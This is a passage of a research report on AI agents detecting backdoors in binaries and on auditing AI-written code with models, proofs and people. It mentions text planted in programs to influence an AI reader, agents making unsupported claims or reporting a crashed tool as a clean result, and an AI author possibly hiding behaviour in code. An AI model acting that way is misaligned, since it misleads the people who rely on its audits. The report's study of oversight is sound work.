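Obfuscation can't explain most of the failures. Grabowski and colleagues didn't heavily obfuscate the backdoors and thought a skilled human analyst could find them relatively easily, though they don't report testing this with people. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one task labelled "obfuscated" in every run, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*. The main difficulty was finding a few malicious lines among hundreds or thousands of functions. Agents often searched for obvious keywords or decompiled functions at random, and some spent their effort on harmless libraries.

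In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and saw that it ran a command, but assumed that this was a normal feature of the program. It never checked the command's source, a message sent over the network, and reached the wrong verdict. The model seems to have fixed on an early hypothesis, as analysts might also do, but this is a single case and nobody tested people on it.

In one of the successes, a function name helped Claude Opus 4.5 find a backdoor within five minutes. The model noticed that a function with "debug header" in its name, which had survived in one of the program's libraries, could run commands. It described this combination as a classic sign of a backdoor. Renaming the function neutrally would have removed part of that clue.

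The agents also reported problems in clean programs, 28% of the time across the models in the original results. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, described a backdoor in how one server handled a setting, although the source code contained none. These binaries had no reported obfuscation, so agents can raise false alarms even when nobody has tried to hide anything.

In the latest BinaryAudit results, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 17% of clean programs and GPT-5.2-Codex at extra-high effort flagged none. The zero is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs. Even 30 runs on clean programs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector should flag fewer than 0.001% of clean programs, and confirming such a low rate would require testing hundreds of thousands of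 them.

Cost also limits how widely anyone could use such agents. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $4.30 and 45 minutes per run. At that price, checking the 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received in one day would cost about $43,000.

### A tool meant to stop AI analysis

In late October 2026, a developer released a free tool intended to stop AI agents from reverse-engineering commercial software. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, tested it in November. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* reports that the tool slowed analysis but did not stop it.

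CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account, reports that SentinelLABS used an agent to analyse a protected file that was probably a version of a Brazilian banking trojan, malware that targets bank customers. The researchers told the agent about the protection tool's methods in advance, and it recovered the malware's core behaviour without running the file.

They also compared agents with and without this briefing on two sample programs that the tool's developer had published. Both agents recovered the main findings, but the one without the briefing reached its limit of 4 million tokens or 80 responses before finishing its report. For that agent, the tool therefore affected how much work the analysis took and how complete the report was, but not whether the agent understood the program. The comparison covers only two programs, and the account gives no usage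 figures for unprotected versions.

A program can also contain text meant to influence the model reading it, and human analysts have no closely comparable weakness. Zeltser recommends running agents in an isolated lab because of this risk.

The tool did little to hide the malware from ordinary antivirus software. CBINEWS reports that 19 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged each of the two protected files that SentinelLABS linked to the trojan. SentinelLABS says the traces the tool leaves in a file can help defenders detect it.

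Those traces show only that somebody used the tool. SentinelLABS found 210 files on VirusTotal that matched its rule for detecting the tool, and at least five antivirus engines had flagged 32 of them. The other 178 may include malware that the engines missed. But the developer made the tool for commercial software, so a detector that treated its traces as proof of malice would probably flag legitimate products too.

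## What the evidence implies for auditing code written by other AI systems

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems write code faster than people can check it thoroughly. An obvious response is to have other models check the code, and the results on obfuscated code seem encouraging. If GPT-6 Astra can work out what a large program does from a binary that keeps its code encrypted, it should be able to read ordinary source code from another model.

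Models that read obfuscated code well can't necessarily audit AI-written code, because an audit differs from these experiments in several ways.

### How auditing differs from reading obfuscated code

Researchers made most of the obfuscated code in these studies with standard tools, which apply the same few transformations every time. Google's CASCADE relies on this regularity, since Gemini only has to find functions that Obfuscator.IO always inserts. Code written by a language model doesn't come from a fixed set of transformations and normally isn't meant to hide anything, so skill at spotting a dispatcher or an opaque predicate is of little use in auditing it.

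Another difference is size, since most of the controlled experiments used functions of a few dozen lines at most. Agents have since solved much larger programs, which narrows the gap, but many software projects are larger still. A change that is harmless by itself can also be harmful in combination with code elsewhere in the project.

Deobfuscation also has a right answer, the original program. An auditor of new code has no original and has to compare the code with what somebody wanted it to do, which may not be written down.

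The most important difference is between code that is hard to read and code that is easy to read but has a hidden purpose. A function that calculates a day's interest by dividing the yearly rate by 360 is easy to read. But some loan contracts use 360 days and others 365, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether it overcharges the customer. Unlike obscure code, this function gives the reader no sign that it needs attention. The closest case in the tests is the Quesma backdoor that Claude Opus 4.6 found but mistook for a normal feature.

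### What a second auditor adds

No auditor in these experiments caught everything, so one remedy is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If they miss shares q₁ and q₂ of the flaws, the share that both miss is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the auditors miss exactly the same flaws. If each auditor misses 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

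| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Out of 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

If two auditors' misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, almost four times as many flaws get past both auditors as would if their misses were unrelated. When both auditors have the same miss rate, ρ equals the error consistency κ that Geirhos and colleagues defined.

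Suppose a person who misses 20% of flaws works with a model that misses 10%. The formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so together they miss 2% of flaws if their misses are unrelated and 5.6% if ρ is 0.3. The worst case is 10%, at a ρ of about 0.67, because the pair can't miss more than the model does alone. Depending on ρ, adding the person therefore removes anywhere from four-fifths of the model's misses to none. The comparisons of people and models measured shared difficulty, so they don't provide ρ.

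*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the necessary counts for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them in a new session without the original conversation, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them with the same instructions.

| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed | Total |
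|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the misses were unrelated, both models should have missed about 54 errors. They both missed 65, which gives a ρ of about 0.31.

This is close to the middle row of the earlier table, but it may not apply to good auditors. The two models missed around 60% of the errors, and two-thirds of the material wasn't code. Some of the correlation probably reflects shared difficulty, since both models were much better at spotting false statements than at noticing missing context. The scoring was also automatic and could credit a model for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

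The same experiment compared pairs of reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. Much of this gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. In the documents where the mixed pair could be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be chance.

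### How alike models' mistakes are

Much larger studies of shared errors use multiple-choice questions instead of code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both answered correctly would be marked wrong for the same answer.

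The 60% figure can't be used as ρ in the formula above. It is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong. Only the second quantity matters for an audit, because all auditors who miss a flaw give the same wrong answer, that the code has no flaw.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that extends error consistency. Like κ, it corrects for accuracy, but it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

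Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, and that this bias remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that shares another model's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct, and a model reviewing code could presumably do the same.

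Two newer studies looked at code directly, but had models write it rather than review it. Their results still matter for auditing because one way to check a function is to have other models write it from the same description and compare the outputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models. If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should both fail about F₁F₂/T of them, or 6 if they fail 20 and 30 of 100 tests. Programs by different models shared far more failures than this, and programs by the same model shared even more. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs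 all came from a single model, majority voting achieved less than 30% of the corresponding gain.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write the same missile-defence program. The students' programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

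Combining programs still helped. Over the million inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times on average. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed less than once, by a rough calculation, so most of the theoretical benefit was lost.

The 1986 experiment shows that people also make the same mistakes as one another. Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different model, or a person, may not help, because the same unclear specification can mislead them too.

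### Models reviewing code by models

The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code.

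These percentages measure how useful the comments were, not how many flaws the reviewer missed. A second test gave better evidence about misses. It used problems that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the current reviewer found with different amounts of reasoning. The reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and reducing its reasoning hurt its performance more on Codex's code.

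The difference may arise because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Codex presumably avoids many of the mistakes it can recognise, so those left in its code would tend to be ones it has trouble recognising. The two sets of problems may also differ in other ways. The test could not include flaws that both generations of model miss, because an earlier model had found every problem in it.

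The reviewer is also deliberately quiet. OpenAI wants comments that maximise

P(correct) × value of the fix − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and the reviewer is only 10% sure there is a problem. The comment is then worth making only if a correct one would save at least 95 minutes. Catching a backdoor would easily save that much time, though catching a clumsy line of code would not. A team worried about hidden behaviour should therefore want a reviewer that reports more of its doubts, even though this means accepting more false alarms.

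*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that a reviewer with no specification can only check code against itself. In three small experiments, Zietsman planted one bug in each of five Python functions. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in all five attempts. The later experiments used functions that look correct unless the reader knows an industry rule. The table shows how many times out of five each model found the bug in the last experiment.

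| Function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule in all five attempts and declared the code correct. No model detected that the medical function broke a rule about which codes can be the main diagnosis.

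The sample is tiny and Zietsman chose the functions to make the point, but the misses had nothing to do with reading ability. The code was clear, but it didn't contain the information needed to see the mistake. A human reviewer who didn't know aviation rules would have missed the fuel bug too. The table is also some evidence against the idea that related models share blind spots. Amazon Q runs a version of Claude, yet it never found the bug in the ship function that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every time.

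Executable specifications, which are examples of correct behaviour that a tool can run, caught every bug. Zietsman acknowledges that this comparison was unfair, because whoever wrote the examples knew where the bugs were.

### AI-written malicious code in use

All of these bugs were accidents or researchers' plants. Public evidence about AI-written code that criminals have actually used is thin.

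In September 2025, Microsoft reported that it had blocked a phishing campaign that probably used AI-generated code to hide its payload. The code was in an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts. The code used business vocabulary and an artificial structure to disguise what it did. This technique resembles misleading renaming more than neutral renaming.

The evidence for AI authorship is indirect. Microsoft's AI tool, Security Copilot, assessed the code as "not something a human would typically write from scratch" because it was complex, wordy and of little practical use. A person could produce similar code with an ordinary obfuscator, so AI authorship is a reasonable guess but not proven. Defenders caught this campaign, but the case doesn't show how many similar ones got through.

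Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, said in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) that she had not knowingly reverse-engineered malware written fully by AI in her current job. She named VoidLink, which the company Check Point disclosed, as an example of such malware. She does see scripts that look AI-written, with a tidy comment on every function, uniformly styled log messages, and sometimes emojis. Advertising-fraud campaigns that once involved tens of apps now involve hundreds.

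Compilation deletes comments, and obfuscation makes the other signs of AI authorship harder to read. Kaye finds it difficult to tell whether a person or an AI designed a custom obfuscation. Counts of AI-written malware are therefore probably too low, and the lack of confirmed cases does not show that it is rare. In the cases described here, people used AI to write code for their own crimes, so these cases provide little evidence about whether an AI system would hide something in code that a user had asked for.

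### Why no auditor can be complete

Better models should miss fewer flaws, but no auditor, human or machine, can judge every possible program correctly. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The argument applies to any behaviour, including harmless behaviour.

Suppose a perfect auditor could take any program and always determine correctly whether it ever prints the word "alarm".

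1. Take any program P and an input for it. Write a new program Q that runs P on that input with P's own output switched off, and then prints "alarm".
2. If P finishes, Q prints "alarm". If P runs forever, Q never reaches the last step and prints nothing.
3. The auditor's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P finishes. Since P could be any program, the auditor could settle this question for all of them.
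4. No procedure can do that. If one existed, somebody could write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no.
5. Given its own text, D would finish if it runs forever and run forever if it finishes. This is impossible, so neither the procedure nor the perfect auditor can exist.

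Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length.

The theorem rules out an auditor that is right about all programs, but it sets no minimum miss rate on the programs people actually write. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so an auditor could in principle check every state, but a single kilobyte has about 10^2,466 possible states, far too many to check in practice.

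An auditor can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "I don't know". It might then never approve a bad program, but it would also turn away some good ones.

### Rejecting, running or proving

The simplest policy of this kind is to reject code that the auditor can't understand. This would work poorly for commercial software, where obfuscation is often legitimate, but it suits AI-written code better. A false alarm on a finished product may block something people need, whereas a false alarm on a model's draft only means the model has to rewrite it. The policy doesn't catch code that is clear but wrong, such as the fuel function.

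Running the code catches some of those cases, provided the tester knows what the answers should be. But it can't rule out a branch that the tests never trigger, a limit that also applied to the agents that used debuggers.

A proof can cover every input. Requiring one avoids Rice's theorem because the author must find an argument for one particular program, and the auditor only checks that each step follows from the previous ones. A small, simple program can do this check. If the author can't find a proof, the auditor rejects the program, even though it may be fine.

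Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs took a few weeks. The researchers started from existing tests that feed random inputs to a library and check that it doesn't crash. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs, Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them.

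*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines. Either is far too much to read, but nobody has to, because the proof checker would reject a wrong step wherever it occurred.

The proofs apply to the compiled programs, so misleading names in the source code can't affect them. But what they guarantee is quite narrow:

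| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 chosen entry points | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs doing one thing at a time | Programs with several threads running at once |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Differences between the model and a real machine |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results and unwanted behaviour that cause none of these |

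The last row matters most for an audit. A version of `count_even` that counted odd numbers would pass such a proof, because it never crashes. So would a program that quietly copied a user's files to a stranger and then exited normally. To rule that out, somebody would have to state and prove another property, such as that the program never opens a network connection. Many useful properties are that precise, but "does nothing the user would object to" isn't.

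Something similar happened with lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, according to kirancodes.me. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the test results. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the program's own code. They found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover, including one in the supporting software that the program runs on.

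Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it, and argues that invented nonsense does no harm in a proof because the checker rejects it. But the checker does not test whether the statement being proved is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells this service, but Zietsman's fuel function supports their argument. If the same model had written both the code and the specification, it might have put the swapped times in both, and the proof would still have passed the checker.

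### Dividing the work between analyst and model

People therefore still have to decide what a program is supposed to do. In malware analysis, they also remain responsible for the verdict. Zeltser distinguishes investigations led by the agent from those led by the analyst. When the agent leads, it plans the work, runs the tools and interprets the output. When the analyst leads, both use the tools and interpret the output. In either case, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Kaye's team at HUMAN Security likewise has a person review every conclusion before releasing it.

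Zeltser suggests giving agents tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing a script that decodes hidden text, searching large logs, explaining a particular function or drafting a report. Several of the recommended checks address failures that turned up in the experiments:

- Agents can settle too early on one explanation, as Claude did with Quesma's backdoor. An analyst with a theory should ask for alternatives and a way to test each one.
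- Agents may adopt whatever verdict the question implies, so the analyst should describe the file neutrally.
- Agents sometimes make claims without evidence. The analyst should ask which tool output supports each finding and confirm that it is really in the log.
- A tool that crashed or ran out of time has not shown that a file is clean, and an agent may report it as if it had.

The two-auditor formula also suggests that a person adds more to an audit by examining at least part of the code before seeing the model's verdict. A person who begins with the model's report will probably look where the model looked and accept some of its mistakes, which raises ρ. Examining the code first takes longer, and the studies here don't measure how much it would lower ρ.

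### Arguments for and against relying on models

The best argument for relying on models is that often no one else is available to audit the code. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,000 people working full time. Without the model, many of these changes would presumably get a hasty review or none, so even a reviewer that misses a lot is an improvement.

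However, people may check code less once a model has checked it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report fewer changes that need fixing later, which suggests that the model's reviews have helped so far, though other things may have changed at the same time.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection, and suggests requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before approving a change. The results of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues weaken the case for this safeguard, because agreement between models means less if their mistakes become more alike as they improve. But better models also make fewer mistakes. Two identical auditors that each miss 1% of flaws let through the same share as two independent auditors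 that each miss 10%, so enough progress could make up for the lost independence.

Zietsman argues that review by a model is circular when the model shares its training with the code's author and has no outside reference. This is a good argument for supplying a specification, but a weaker one against model reviewers. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed its own code in a new session and got an F1 of 40.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's best score of 37.2%, though Song didn't test whether the difference was more than chance. Human reviewers also often share training and assumptions with the author, and they too need to know what the code is for.

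A more serious objection is that almost all this evidence concerns accidental bugs, planted errors or code from standard obfuscators. An AI author that meant to hide something might produce code unlike any of these, and auditors could miss it far more often than they miss bugs. Human auditors have the same problem, but that gives no reason to trust either them or the models. Proofs and tests are more useful here because they check what the program does, whatever its author intended, as long as somebody has specified the behaviour that matters.
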